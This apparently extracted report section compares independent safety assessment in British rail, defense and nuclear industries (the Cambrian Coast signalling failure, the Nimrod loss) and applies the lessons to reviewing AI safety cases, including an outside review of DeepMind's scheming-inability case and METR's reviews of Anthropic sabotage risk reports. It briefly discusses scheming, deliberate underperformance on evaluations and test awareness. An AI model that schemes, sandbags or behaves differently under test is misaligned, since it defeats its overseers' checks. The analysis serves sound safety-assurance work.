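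The next morning, a train passed through a 30 km/h restriction at about 80 km/h. Nobody was hurt, and the driver reported the fault. Three earlier trains had crossed the affected line, but none of their drivers had reported a problem.

*Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), traces the fault to the design. The supplier, Ansaldo STS, had built GEST to the second of four safety levels, although speed data needed the fourth and strictest. To compensate, signallers had to compare their display with a printed list after each restart. This check only worked if the display got its information separately from the upload, but the same software handled both. When that software stopped, probably because of a corrupted database, the speed limits did not load and the old data stayed on the screen.

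The safety case argued that GEST was closely based on a version for a French high-speed line, which met its safety requirements. The independent safety assessor, Lloyd's Register Rail, noticed that it didn't mention the French design was unfinished. The assessor raised an observation in its most serious category because it had seen no full independent assessment of the French version. Ansaldo replied that there was no safety case for GEST as a product because the French railway, SNCF, had not required one. Ansaldo sent SNCF's review of a document about the whole French signaling system, in which SNCF had raised five issues relevant to GEST. All five had since been closed, and Lloyd's Register Rail closed its observation on the basis of this review.

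The French engineers later changed their design to retain speed limits after a restart, so that track maintenance staff would not have to check the limits each time. The change also removed the weakness, which the engineers did not know about, but the weakness remained in the Welsh system.

RAIB points out that the assessor could have asked Ansaldo for more justification or reported the matter to the safety case approval panel at Network Rail, the track owner. The panel would then have seen more clearly that the case departed from the normal process, and might have asked for further assurance. RAIB reminds assessors to find out how thorough another body's review was before accepting its conclusions. It also asks them to be extra vigilant when a case relies on an earlier project that did not follow the standard, and to check that the earlier use was comparable.

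Other reviewers besides the assessor also missed the flaw. Network Rail had reviewed the requirements for GEST, but RAIB thinks it probably lacked the experience to do so rigorously. Lloyd's Register Rail had to review the design documents, but its remit apparently did not include examining those requirements critically. Another body checked the signaling against European technical rules, which did not cover GEST. With so many reviewers, each could easily have assumed that another had checked the requirements.

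The case does not directly test the accredited model, because the system entered full service in March 2011, before Regulation 402/2013, and its assessor was the kind named in the signaling standards. A vertical slice through the speed limits would have given an accredited assessment body a good chance of doing better. Ansaldo's hazard log contained a requirement that the display always match the data in the signaling computer, and its records cited "test 27" as the proof. RAIB found nothing in test 27 that would give that assurance. An assessor who followed the requirement down to its evidence would have examined the same test.

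That depends on the assessor ranking the hazard highly and on the contract allowing them to examine it. Accreditation would not have helped if they had again gone no further than SNCF's review. The assessor's successor company, Ricardo, told RAIB that it had revised its methods to gain accreditation and comply with the regulation. It now checks more systematically that developers have recorded their assumptions and have evidence for every safety requirement. This is encouraging, although it is the company's own account.

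RAIB also wanted Network Rail to write a procedure for its role as a client, including what it expects of assessors and how closely it reviews their work. By June 2023, Network Rail had reported that its actions were complete, according to RAIB's *Recommendation Status Report* (2023). The regulator closed the recommendation for a technical fix in March 2024 (Stewart, 2024, *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line*), more than six years after the trains ran without their speed limits.

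### What an AI regime could copy

Much of the working method would transfer to AI with little change. Without any new law, a developer could appoint its assessor before training ends, let the assessor choose which risks to trace to the evidence, and publish the points on which the two disagree. The report template would also be useful, because AI assessors' access to the model and time for the work can vary a great deal.

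The criteria for a significant change also suit AI well. A developer cannot recall model weights once it has published them, so publishing them would score badly on reversibility. The criterion about recent changes would catch a model that changes a lot through a series of small updates. But the developer should not be the only judge of significance, since no AI regulator routinely reviews these decisions as the rail regulator does. A regime could list changes that always count as significant, such as a new model, a new ability to act without supervision or the removal of a safeguard.

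Accreditation would be harder to copy for AI. Rail accreditors can check whether an applicant understands braking systems or wheelsets, and can compare its reports with accepted practice. An AI accreditor would first need agreement on what a good assessment looks like. AI companies could also justify in-house assessors by arguing, as in rail, that expertise is scarce, and they would be right. But a rail company's internal assessor still has to satisfy an accreditor or a public authority, and AI companies should be allowed in-house assessors only under the same supervision.

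The largest gap is in the ways of showing that a risk is acceptable. A rail developer can rely on a code of practice if the industry widely recognizes it and it controls the hazard. Rules about how a company should organize its risk management would not be enough. Frontier AI has hardly any technical rules that a developer could follow and then consider a risk such as scheming dealt with.

Reference systems are scarce too. Under the rail rules, a reference system must have been proven in use, with similar functions and under similar conditions to the new one. A developer might cite its previous model, which did no serious harm, but a few months of service is a short record, and developers usually release a new model because it can do things the old one could not. The Cambrian case shows how such a comparison can fail even for conventional software. In RAIB's summary of the case, chief inspector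 Simon French said that digital systems often consist of "black boxes" whose workings are hard to know, particularly when they come from another application.

The remaining option is explicit estimation. Under the rail rules, an estimate must be accurate enough that minor changes to its assumptions do not lead to significantly different safety requirements. Few estimates of catastrophic AI risk would meet this standard. An AI assessor will therefore spend much of their time on arguments about estimates, which a rail developer can avoid whenever a code or a reference system covers the hazard. These arguments will rest largely on expert judgment. Developers could start to improve this situation by recording, for each model they release, who used it, with which tools and safeguards, and what went wrong, so that some of those models might eventually serve as reference systems.

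## Advisers and internal challengers: the defense and nuclear models

British defense and nuclear projects do without the kind of accreditation that rail assessors hold and can lose. In defense, the customer usually hires an outsider to check both the contractor's work and the customer's own. In nuclear power, the operator's own staff do much of the checking, backed by a regulator that can refuse permission. AI companies already hire outside reviewers and employ internal safety teams, so they could copy much of either model before anyone sets up an accreditor.

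### A nuclear job moved to defense

The defense role began as a copy of a nuclear one. Interim Defence Standard 00-56, which the Ministry of Defence published in 1991, was written mainly by Froome and Robin Bloomfield. They drew on their experience at the Central Electricity Generating Board, then the state power utility, during the public inquiry into its plan for the Sizewell B reactor. The utility's health and safety department scrutinized safety independently of the people who ran the power stations, at every level up to the board. It also dealt with the nuclear regulator on the utility's behalf.

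Defense had no statutory regulator, so Froome and Bloomfield meant their "independent safety assessor" to do part of a regulator's work as well as give an independent opinion. The late change of title to "auditor" made the job sound like checking paperwork against a plan. A contractor could therefore refuse to hand over the data behind its failure rates by arguing that analyzing data is not an auditor's job. Froome answers that the contractor must cooperate if the auditor judges the data essential to the safety argument.

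The drafters expected the contractor to appoint the auditor. At the time, the ministry had Crown immunity, a legal protection for the state, and people saw safety as largely the contractor's responsibility. The ministry later lost that immunity and took on more of its own regulation, and its project teams came to hire most auditors. With this arrangement, an auditor may go easy on a project team that plainly resents the audit, and a team may keep an ineffective auditor for fear of seeming to interfere. Checking the auditor's coverage of the safety argument, as Froome recommends, should ease both problems.

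### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, the RAF reconnaissance aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refueling in mid-air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, led the official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009). *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, a reprint of its executive summary, concludes that fuel most probably overflowed during the refueling and ignited on a hot-air duct.

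The Nimrod's safety case, which dates from 2001 to 2005, should have caught this danger. Three organizations had a part in it:

- BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases. It left 40 percent of the hazards "open" and 30 percent "unclassified". The fire hazard from the duct, listed as H73, was both.
- The ministry's Nimrod project team carried out the third phase, in which it dealt with the outstanding hazards. It rated H73 "tolerable".
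- QinetiQ, a defense technology company, acted as independent adviser.

At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the other two the impression that it had finished the work, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open. QinetiQ did not adequately brief the person it sent to the critical meeting. According to Haddon-Cave, QinetiQ asked no intelligent questions at these meetings, and later signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. It also failed to check whether BAE Systems had rated the risks properly or included evidence that they were under control. Froome's measure would have exposed this at once, because QinetiQ's coverage of the argument was close to zero.

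QinetiQ never clarified its role, and the project team failed to properly appoint anyone to audit the safety case. The ministry therefore formally had an independent adviser, but nobody had clearly taken on the job of challenging the case. The project team also didn't read the reports carefully. Each party could be reassured by the others' involvement, as could the several reviewers of the Welsh signaling system.

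Haddon-Cave also found a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who believed this treated the safety case as paperwork. But the record was weaker support for this belief than it looked. The manufacturer had added the permanent refueling equipment in about 1989, so the earlier years provided little evidence about an overflow during refueling. There had also been warnings, including a ruptured duct on another Nimrod in November 2004.

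The inquiry concluded that the safety case was "a lamentable job from start to finish" and that a careful one would have prevented the loss of the aircraft. Haddon-Cave held BAE Systems and the project team substantially responsible for the safety case's failure, and QinetiQ partly responsible. BAE Systems replied that nobody would ever finally determine the cause of the accident, as quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. Investigators lacked most of the wreckage, so some doubt about the source of the fuel is reasonable. That doubt does little to excuse the safety case, which had not assessed the fire hazard from the duct, wherever the fuel came from.

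Another part of the inquiry's report, *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, explains why the project team paid so little attention. The ministry's logistics organization was trying to cut its costs by 20 percent in about five years. Meanwhile, the ministry dropped full airworthiness audits and removed a tier of senior officers who had overseen the project team's leader. The leader reported feeling "abandoned". In 1998, an independent team had warned that the Nimrod force was trying to do the same work with far fewer people, but officials dismissed its findings as "crew-room level" comment. The reviewers did their job well, but their report made little difference because nobody had to act on it or explain why not.

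### What the inquiry recommended

Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reports that the review made 90 recommendations. One was to create an independent authority for military airworthiness. Several concerned safety cases, and Haddon-Cave (2017) repeated these in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to the nuclear industry. He said the ministry should rename safety cases "risk cases", so that the people writing them would look for dangers instead of arguing for a conclusion they already held. He also said it should write them in-house, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, very few of whom had known that the Nimrod safety case existed.

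An organization can write its safety case in-house and still have an outsider check it. The writers need to know the aircraft, and the checker needs to have no stake in the answer. On the Nimrod, the writers had too little contact with the crews, and the outsider responsible for checking their work failed to do so.

Haddon-Cave also complained that audits of military safety cases tended to examine process rather than substance. A witness at the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash had already said that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. The change of title in 1991 probably made the problem worse in military audits, although rail auditors had the same habit without such a change.

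### Defense auditors since Nimrod

After the Nimrod accident, the ministry's equipment and support organization, DE&S, reviewed its safety work and found that projects were using auditors inconsistently. *The Use of Independent Safety Auditors in DE&S* (DE&S, 2011) provides model contract terms and says that every auditor should have written terms of reference, which DE&S describes as a key finding of the Nimrod inquiry. It recommends that projects needing detailed advice hire separate consultants, and it advises against the abbreviation "ISA" because a reader might take it to mean "independent safety adviser".

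The model duties go well beyond an ordinary audit. The auditor reviews the safety case, the hazard log and the test reports, and may carry out separate analyses. They check that the safety measures in the hazard log exist in the design, the operating procedures and the training courses. They may watch the meetings where others accept risks, but must take no part in the decision. They also log every problem they raise and what became of it. They must distinguish fact from opinion in their reports and send each report to the contractor and the project manager at the same time, which makes it harder for either to have it softened before the other sees it.

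Froome and the DE&S guidance both divide competence into technical knowledge, auditing skill, and behavior. Technical knowledge includes safety engineering and the particular equipment. DE&S prefers a team of named people, because one person rarely knows enough to assess a complex project. Behavior includes the ability to hold a position under pressure without becoming confrontational, and QinetiQ's silence at the handover meetings shows why that matters. Bidders have no accreditor to vouch for them, so they have to demonstrate their competence to the project. DE&S also points project teams to a list of organizations that the ministry has already vetted. In 2005, Froome knew of only one independent certification scheme in Britain, and it had very few registrants.

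Froome accepts that a contractor may turn down an auditor from a rival company, because a nondisclosure agreement cannot remove knowledge from a person's head. This makes auditors with the right experience harder to find. The shortage would probably be worse in frontier AI, where many of the people who understand the largest models work for a handful of competitors.

An auditor who finds a serious problem has a right and a duty to raise it with the project team or the contractor, even when it falls outside their terms of reference. If that fails, they should take it to the relevant authorities and the ministry's safety management office. They should also say so if their budget is too small. DE&S tells project teams that a lack of money is a poor reason to limit an audit, since correcting what a weak audit missed costs far more than limiting it saves.

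A customer who overrules the auditor should record a robust justification. The record is useful after an accident, and perhaps before one, because a manager may hesitate to sign a weak justification. It does little good if nobody outside the project reads it.

#### The 2023 standard

Defence Standard 00-056 descends from the 1991 standard. Issue 8 of its Part 1, *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), makes the Ministry of Defence, not the contractor, responsible for appointing the independent safety auditor. The contractor must also have its own safety auditor, who checks whether the contractor followed its safety plan. This leaves the independent auditor free to judge whether the plan itself was good.

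The contractor must give the independent auditor, "if one is appointed", "reasonable access" to its safety information. The information must be complete enough for someone else to review and repeat the safety analysis. If something such as a foreign export control prevents access, the contractor must tell the ministry as early as possible, and the parties try to find a way around it. This is a firmer right than many outside reviewers of AI systems have, although "reasonable" is open to interpretation.

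The words "if one is appointed" also matter, because the standard does not itself require the ministry to appoint anyone. In 2011, requirements varied by type of equipment. The rules for ships required an auditor unless the project was simple or low-risk, while those for land systems only recommended one for projects with significant risk or complexity. Higher-risk aircraft systems needed both an audit of the process and a technical evaluation of the evidence.

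In Issue 8, the Ministry of Defence still uses the term "safety case" rather than the new name Haddon-Cave proposed. Contractors still write many safety cases, but only an accountable person in the ministry can decide that a risk is acceptable.

Issue 8 also has notes on machine learning. Where a contractor cannot trace a safety requirement into a trained model, it has to argue in some other way that the system meets the requirement. The contractor and the ministry need to plan early how to keep large, fast-changing data sets accessible, because an auditor who asks for the training data a year later may otherwise find that it has changed.

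#### The 2026 audit manual

JSP 815 is the ministry's separate policy on how its own organizations manage safety. The Ministry of Defence's *Audit Manual* (2026), part of that policy, describes three "lines of defence". The people who carry out an activity check their own work, then people who oversee its management check it, and finally people entirely independent of that part of the ministry check it.

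Auditors under this manual check whether an organization complies with the policy and whether its safety arrangements work in practice. They interview staff and visit sites, then choose one of four ratings, from "unsatisfactory" to "substantial" assurance. They do not judge whether a particular aircraft or missile is safe, so an organization could receive a "substantial" rating even if one of its safety cases is bad.

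The manual also places far fewer limits on advice. It describes consultancy as a common part of the auditor's role, and tells audit leaders to offer it when a safety system is incomplete. The auditor must stay free of conflicts of interest, but needs to be independent of the activity only "whenever possible". Someone who helps design a safety system and rates it a year later would be judging their own work. Allowing this may be tolerable for routine improvement of an organization, but it would be a bad rule for the person judging a safety case, who is also called an auditor.

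### Four layers of review in nuclear power

British nuclear operators work under a site license. Its conditions require them to have adequate arrangements for producing and assessing safety cases. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) enforces these conditions, and a new safety case with major consequences can pass through four layers:

1. Peer review. People with the right technical knowledge read the case and look for errors. They may have other jobs at the operator.
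2. Independent nuclear safety assessment. Assessors inside the operator, but outside the team responsible for the work, judge whether the case is adequate.
3. The nuclear safety committee. A group that includes at least one outsider considers the case and advises the operator.
4. ONR. The regulator can carry out its own assessment, and can refuse permission for steps such as starting up a new reactor.

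The boundary between the first two layers varies. ONR's *Nuclear Safety Advice and Independent Challenge* (2023), a guide for its inspectors, says that some operators use "peer review" and "independent nuclear safety assessment" as names for the same activity. Whatever the name, someone with no part in the work should examine every new case or modification that might affect nuclear safety, in depth proportionate to the hazard.

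Military nuclear projects follow the civil practice. According to DE&S, safety auditors on these projects check only processes, while separate peer reviewers and nuclear safety assessors examine the substance. Giving the two jobs to different people settled the confusion over the word "auditor" in nuclear projects.

#### Assessors on the payroll

ONR normally expects an operator to have an internal oversight team, which some call the "internal regulator". The team should be able to look into anything that affects nuclear safety. It should report to the most senior safety director and, through that person, have direct access to the board. If it thinks an activity is dangerous, it can advise management to stop it.

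In one respect this team can have more power than a defense auditor. ONR's inspectors look for arrangements that require the team's agreement before certain important steps, such as returning equipment to service, which gives it something close to a veto over those steps. Elsewhere the team can send management a letter of concern. ONR wants the operator to consider requiring a formal reply, which should include reasons if management decides not to act. Such a rule would have helped the 1998 Nimrod reviewers.

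ONR wants challengers clearly separated from safety advisers, in different teams if necessary. Advisers help managers do the work properly and may be responsible for some of it themselves. Good advice reduces the number of mistakes that reach the challengers.

#### The nuclear safety committee

Licence Condition 13 requires every operator to have a nuclear safety committee. ONR's *Technical Inspection Guide*, updated in March 2026, sets out the condition in full. The committee must have at least seven members, and at least five of them, including one independent of the operator, must attend each meeting. Deputies do not count toward the five. ONR approves the committee's terms of reference and can have a member removed.

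An independent member may receive a fee for sitting on the committee but must not benefit financially from the operator in any other way. This rules out employees, directors, contractors and consultants. A retired employee may join, but cannot be the only independent member. People from a firm that works for the operator qualify only if effective barriers separate them from that work.

The committee only advises. ONR doesn't want operators to ask the committee for approval, because that would undermine its advisory role. The committee may still recommend that the operator reject a safety case. If the operator intends to reject any of the committee's advice, it must tell ONR as soon as practicable and explain why.

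This is probably the most useful rule in the condition. One outsider among five members can easily lose an argument, and the operator is free to ignore the whole committee, but the regulator learns of the disagreement while it can still intervene. A defense project team, by contrast, may simply file its reasons.

The definition of advice may leave a loophole. ONR counts a point as advice only if failing to act on it could significantly affect nuclear safety or lead to a breach of the license. An operator need not report that it has rejected a lesser point, so it has a reason to prefer that the committee describe its concerns as lesser points. However, the operator must send ONR a full record of each meeting's discussions within 14 days, and an inspector who reads it can see whether a serious objection was treated as a minor one.

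#### How much four layers add

Suppose each of the four layers misses a particular flaw one time in five. If the layers fail independently, all four miss it only once in 625 times. If they all rely on the same faulty analysis, all four may miss it nearly one time in five, and the extra layers raise confidence without adding much protection.

Real reviews fall somewhere between these extremes. The committee is not responsible for detailed assessment, so it depends heavily on what the operator's staff give it. The internal assessors share an employer, and often a training, with the authors. ONR asks for challenge that is diverse as well as independent, and that repeats existing checks instead of assuming they work. It also wants committees to have a range of experience, perhaps including people from other industries. These measures are sensible, but there is no formula for how far they move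 the odds from one in five toward one in 625.

### What ONR means by independence

ONR defines independence as freedom from conditions that threaten a person's ability to carry out their responsibilities without bias. In practice, it looks for someone who:

- does not manage the activity
- has no vested interest in it
- did not help to develop the idea or decision under review

The challenger should also know enough to question the reasoning.

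This definition allows an engineer from elsewhere in the company to qualify, although their pay and promotion still depend on the company's success. ONR deals with this partly through reporting lines and partly through the stricter financial test for outside committee members. Froome's test for defense auditors is that a searching assessment should improve the assessor's career prospects, not damage them. Many internal assessors would probably fail this test at a company where everyone is waiting for a launch.

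ONR therefore also asks inspectors to judge whether the organization has a "challenge culture", in which people expect to give and receive criticism as part of ordinary work. Some of its signs are easy to produce on request, such as a safety policy that praises a questioning attitude. Others are harder to fake:

- The board includes non-executive directors who can commission independent advice.
- The board tracks the actions that follow from a challenge until someone has completed them.
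- Managers ask for bad news as well as good, and support the people who bring it.
- Management answers letters of concern in writing, especially when it disagrees.
- Other organizations review how well the company handles challenge.

An inspector can verify most of these from minutes, letters and interviews, but they still need interpretation. A company with no letters of concern on file may have had no problems worth reporting, or its employees may be afraid to write one. An inspector would learn more by asking about the last launch that somebody delayed, and what happened to that person afterwards, than by counting letters.

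An AI company could set up an internal assessment team and an advisory committee along these lines within months. It could give the team direct access to the board and require the team's agreement before a release. The regulator is harder to copy. Without one, the company does not have to tell anyone outside when management rejects the committee's advice. The nearest substitute would be for the company to commit in advance to publishing such rejections, or to sending them to an outside body free to speak about them.

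### Rail, defense and nuclear compared

In all three industries the developer, customer or operator can proceed against the assessor's opinion, at least until a regulator intervenes. None requires anyone to publish the assessor's findings. The public learned what assessors had missed on the Welsh railway and the Nimrod because official investigators reported it after the failures. Frontier AI has been slightly more open, since the outside reviewers of DeepMind's scheming case published their criticisms, though no rule required the company to let them.

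| | Rail (EU) | Defense (UK) | Nuclear (UK) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the assessor | The developer, normally from accredited or recognized bodies | The Ministry of Defence, if it decides to have one | The operator, for internal assessors and the committee; ONR can have a committee member removed |
| Who pays | The developer | Usually the ministry's project team | The operator, through salaries and committee fees |
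| What access the assessor gets | The developer's evidence on how it managed the risks; the assessor reports what the contract excluded | "Reasonable access" to the contractor's safety information, subject to limits such as export controls | ONR expects internal assessors to face no limits on safety matters; the committee sees what the operator refers to it, and ONR can add to the list |
| Who can overrule the assessor | The developer, which must document its reasons | The project team, which should record its reasons | Management, except where a step needs the internal assessors' agreement; it must tell ONR if it rejects committee advice, and ONR can refuse permission |
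| Duty to publish the findings | None; the report goes to the developer and supports its declaration to the regulator | None; reports go to the project team and the contractor | None; committee minutes go to ONR within 14 days |

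## Carrying out an independent assessment of an AI safety case

An outsider who reviews a published AI safety case can use much of the rail assessor's method, but has to reconstruct documents that a rail developer would hand over. Six people reviewed DeepMind's scheming case this way and described the process in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Each worked about one day a week for three months, roughly four person-months in total. Between them they knew safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and model evaluation, though some had never worked on a safety case. DeepMind explained what it meant by the top claim before they started and was able to comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise they relied on public documents.

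An assessor can take the work in this order, which is close to theirs:

1. Fix the decision and the scope.
2. Define the harm.
3. Model the system and its setting.
4. List routes to harm independently of the developer.
5. Check the logic.
6. Weigh the evidence.
7. Build counter-cases.
8. Report.

Before any of this, each member of the team should read the case alone and write down their doubts. In the DeepMind review, these first notes contained many of the problems that the reviewers spelled out in later weeks, and the members with the most relevant experience spotted the most. The notes also contained good points that nobody developed. One was that the case treats the ability to scheme as all-or-nothing, when it might be partial. The reviewers noticed the omission only when they reread the notes at the end and had no time left to pursue it.

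### The decision, the scope and the harm

An assessor needs to know what decision a safety case will inform before judging whether its argument is good enough. The reviewers of DeepMind's case listed fourteen purposes that DeepMind might have had for it, from supporting a deployment decision to heading off regulation, and could not tell which was right. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the public summary that accompanied the model, cites the case, which suggests that it supported the release. But a later version of DeepMind's safety framework describes the company's approach to misalignment as exploratory.

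They then applied the standards for a deployment decision. This was reasonable because people may rely on a published safety case whatever its authors intended. But it makes some of the criticism look harsher than it is, since few research papers include a full set of hazard analyses.

The scope was also unclear. The top claim is broad, but the case seems to cover only harm from misalignment. The reviewers could not tell whether it included harm from plain mistakes, or from a person misusing a model that was also scheming. The case also contains no argument about when it expires. This matters because DeepMind has commercial reasons to strengthen some of the abilities the case says the model lacks, such as situational awareness, which makes a model more useful as an agent. The reviewers wanted the case to state what observed behavior would make it invalid.

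DeepMind had left "severe harm" undefined, writing in a separate paper on its approach to safety that society, not DeepMind, should decide which harms count as severe. DeepMind has a point, since how much harm to tolerate is a question of values. But nobody can test a claim until its main term is defined, and a developer can adopt a provisional threshold without claiming to speak for society. The reviewers based their own threshold on two existing scales. By their account, New York's RAISE Act sets the line for catastrophic harm at more than 50 people dead or severely injured, or a billion dollars of damage, while a British government scale puts severe harm at 101 to 1,000 deaths, thousands of casualties or billions of pounds.

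### The system and the routes to harm

The reviewers next needed to know exactly what the case covered, because an assessor who guesses wrong will examine the wrong hazards. "The model" might mean the language model alone, or the model together with its tools, long-term memory and safeguards. The case does not say how many copies would run or what happens after an update. It describes the setting as "internal deployment", which could mean within DeepMind or across all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products that billions of people use.

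To check DeepMind's account of the risks, the team brainstormed ways an internally deployed model might cause severe harm and developed four routes in detail. Some lead directly to harm, while others first weaken the safeguards needed for a later model, for example because staff gradually come to rely too much on AI. Most importantly, the team found that ordinary unreliability could cause severe harm without any scheming, so even a flawless version of DeepMind's argument would leave part of the risk unaddressed.

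The assessor also uses this step to decide how demanding to be. Borrowing from car safety, the reviewers asked how bad the harm could be, how exposed people would be to it, and whether anyone could control the situation. The harm was severe by definition, exposure could be high if all of Google used the model, and control was uncertain, so they concluded that the case needed rigorous evidence.

They thought the developer should have supplied much of this work. They say that with closer contact, they could have rejected the case quickly because of the problems they found early, and asked for the missing analyses before going further. An assessor with the power to send a case back should usually do that. Reconstructing the developer's hazard analysis is slow, and an assessor who does too much of it may end up judging their own work.

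### Checking the logic

Simplified, DeepMind's argument runs:

- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both stealth at the level of the best humans and basic situational awareness.
- The model lacks at least one of them.
- Therefore it cannot cause severe harm through misalignment.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Two reviewers took one branch of the argument each, looked for reasons to doubt every element (defeaters), and then criticized each other's work. They recorded the defeaters on a diagram of the argument to show which claim each one casts doubt on.

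The second premise looks easy to defend if severe harm requires both stealth and situational awareness, because DeepMind then has to show only that the model lacks one of them. But if a model could cause severe harm without exceptional stealth, evidence that it lacks stealth no longer helps, and the whole case depends on showing that it lacks situational awareness.

The reviewers therefore searched for counterexamples and offered two. On July 19, 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in Britain alone. On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In both cases, someone had access to an important system and the ordinary checks failed, though nobody was hiding anything.

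Knight Capital's loss is less than half of the reviewers' billion-dollar threshold, so by their definition only CrowdStrike counts as severe harm. DeepMind could also object that both were accidents, whereas its claim concerns a model with its own aims. That objection is weaker when the examples are applied to another premise in the case, that humans under default oversight "cannot cause severe harm". CrowdStrike's staff presumably worked under some oversight of this kind, and severe harm still followed. DeepMind labeled the support for this premise "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph that argues from how companies have historically supervised their employees.

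The label "expert consensus" was also unjustified. It rested on two works, a 2022 essay by Ajeya Cotra on the forum LessWrong and a 2024 conference paper by Ngo, Chan and Mindermann. For each claim the conclusion depends on, an assessor should read the cited works and write down the strongest statement each one supports. If that statement is weaker than the claim in the safety case, the difference is a defeater.

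### Weighing the evidence

DeepMind's remaining support came mostly from tests on which the model did badly. To weigh such a result, the reviewers asked how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false:

P(result, if the claim is true) / P(result, if the claim is false)

Suppose a model without some dangerous ability would fail a test 95 percent of the time. If a model with the ability would fail only 5 percent of the time, a failure favors the claim of inability by 19 to 1. If a capable model would fail 60 percent of the time, perhaps because the test gives it poorer tools than it would have in real use, the ratio drops to about 1.6 to 1, and a failure is only weak evidence of inability.

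The reviewers used five verbal grades, from "strong confirmation" to "disconfirmation", rather than publishing ratios like these. The inputs would have been highly subjective, and many of the test results overlapped, so multiplying the ratios would have counted the same evidence twice. The reviewers asked whether the tests captured the right ability, whether the model clearly did badly on them, and whether the results carried over to deployment. The last was the weak point for both stealth and situational awareness.

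They found this step the least useful. The two members who did it thought it had made them look at the evidence from several angles, but the outputs were "not directly useful", and they recommend it only if time permits. The team did not assess confidence in the top claim, because that makes little sense while the logic is unsound and serious defeaters remain. A team with half the time could probably skip the formal weighing and still reach most of the same findings.

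### Counter-cases and the report

A counter-case is a structured argument, with its own claims and evidence, that the safety case does not justify deployment. The reviewers brainstormed several and developed the best three:

- The evaluations cannot carry the weight DeepMind places on them. They are narrow and partly overlap, and DeepMind had not ruled out that the model was deliberately underperforming.
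- DeepMind relies too much on human oversight. It does not specify what the oversight consists of, and people cannot necessarily check work that an AI produces faster and in much greater volume than an employee would.
- Tests of the product are not enough. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine also examine how an organization develops and manages its products.

If an assessor only lists defects, the developer can fix them one at a time without addressing the main problem. A counter-case is harder to answer this way, because the developer has to say which step of the argument is wrong.

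The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, to offset the developer's bias in the other direction. A report written with that aim should also record what the developer did well, or readers cannot tell a weak case from a hostile review. The reviewers credited DeepMind with a clear argument, thoughtful evaluations that it released publicly, and unusual openness about possible defeaters. DeepMind had listed several defeaters itself and stated that the case would still hold in the near future, but it did not estimate the remaining risk or explain why that risk was acceptable.

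The review therefore achieved a good deal in four person-months. However, the reviewers themselves judged the exercise worthwhile, and one of them, Robin Bloomfield, helped invent the Assurance 2.0 method they were trying out. A separate review of the same case by a second team would show how much the findings depend on who does the review. Readers can check the main findings themselves by looking in the case for a definition of severe harm or a description of the deployment.

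### Reviewing from inside

An assessor inside the company can ask for missing information. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, has moved toward this position at Anthropic. Since 2025 it has reviewed the company's risk reports, which, much like safety cases, argue that the risk from particular models is low. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models.

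METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the claim that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was "very low but not negligible". Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions, so METR could compare the public version with the full one. In March 2026, METR (2026) accepted the same claim for Claude Opus 4.6, but said several subclaims were weak without more analysis and experiments. It suspected that the model's awareness of being tested had weakened the results. It also said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. METR was right to disclose this, but a few weeks without a major incident is weak evidence about the risk of rare catastrophes.

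In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that the same model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The argument drew on a survey about how people used the model. METR objected to the small sample and the coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. It judged the evidence inadequate but agreed with the conclusion, because its own evaluations and the absence of public reports of such automation supported it.

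METR's access to information and its freedom to report varied a lot. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) worked mainly from scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview, and ran a few tests of its own over ten business days. Anthropic could edit the summary before METR signed off on it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed that review or redacted any part of it, but made no redactions.

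On October 15, 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic reasoned that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it would let outsiders see the material and publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received Anthropic equipment and workspace. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, adds that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require some redactions.

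#### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

The first large product of this closer access was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. This matters for safety because a developer whose models improve faster has less time to notice a danger and respond. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, or about six person-months, and held around fifteen interviews.

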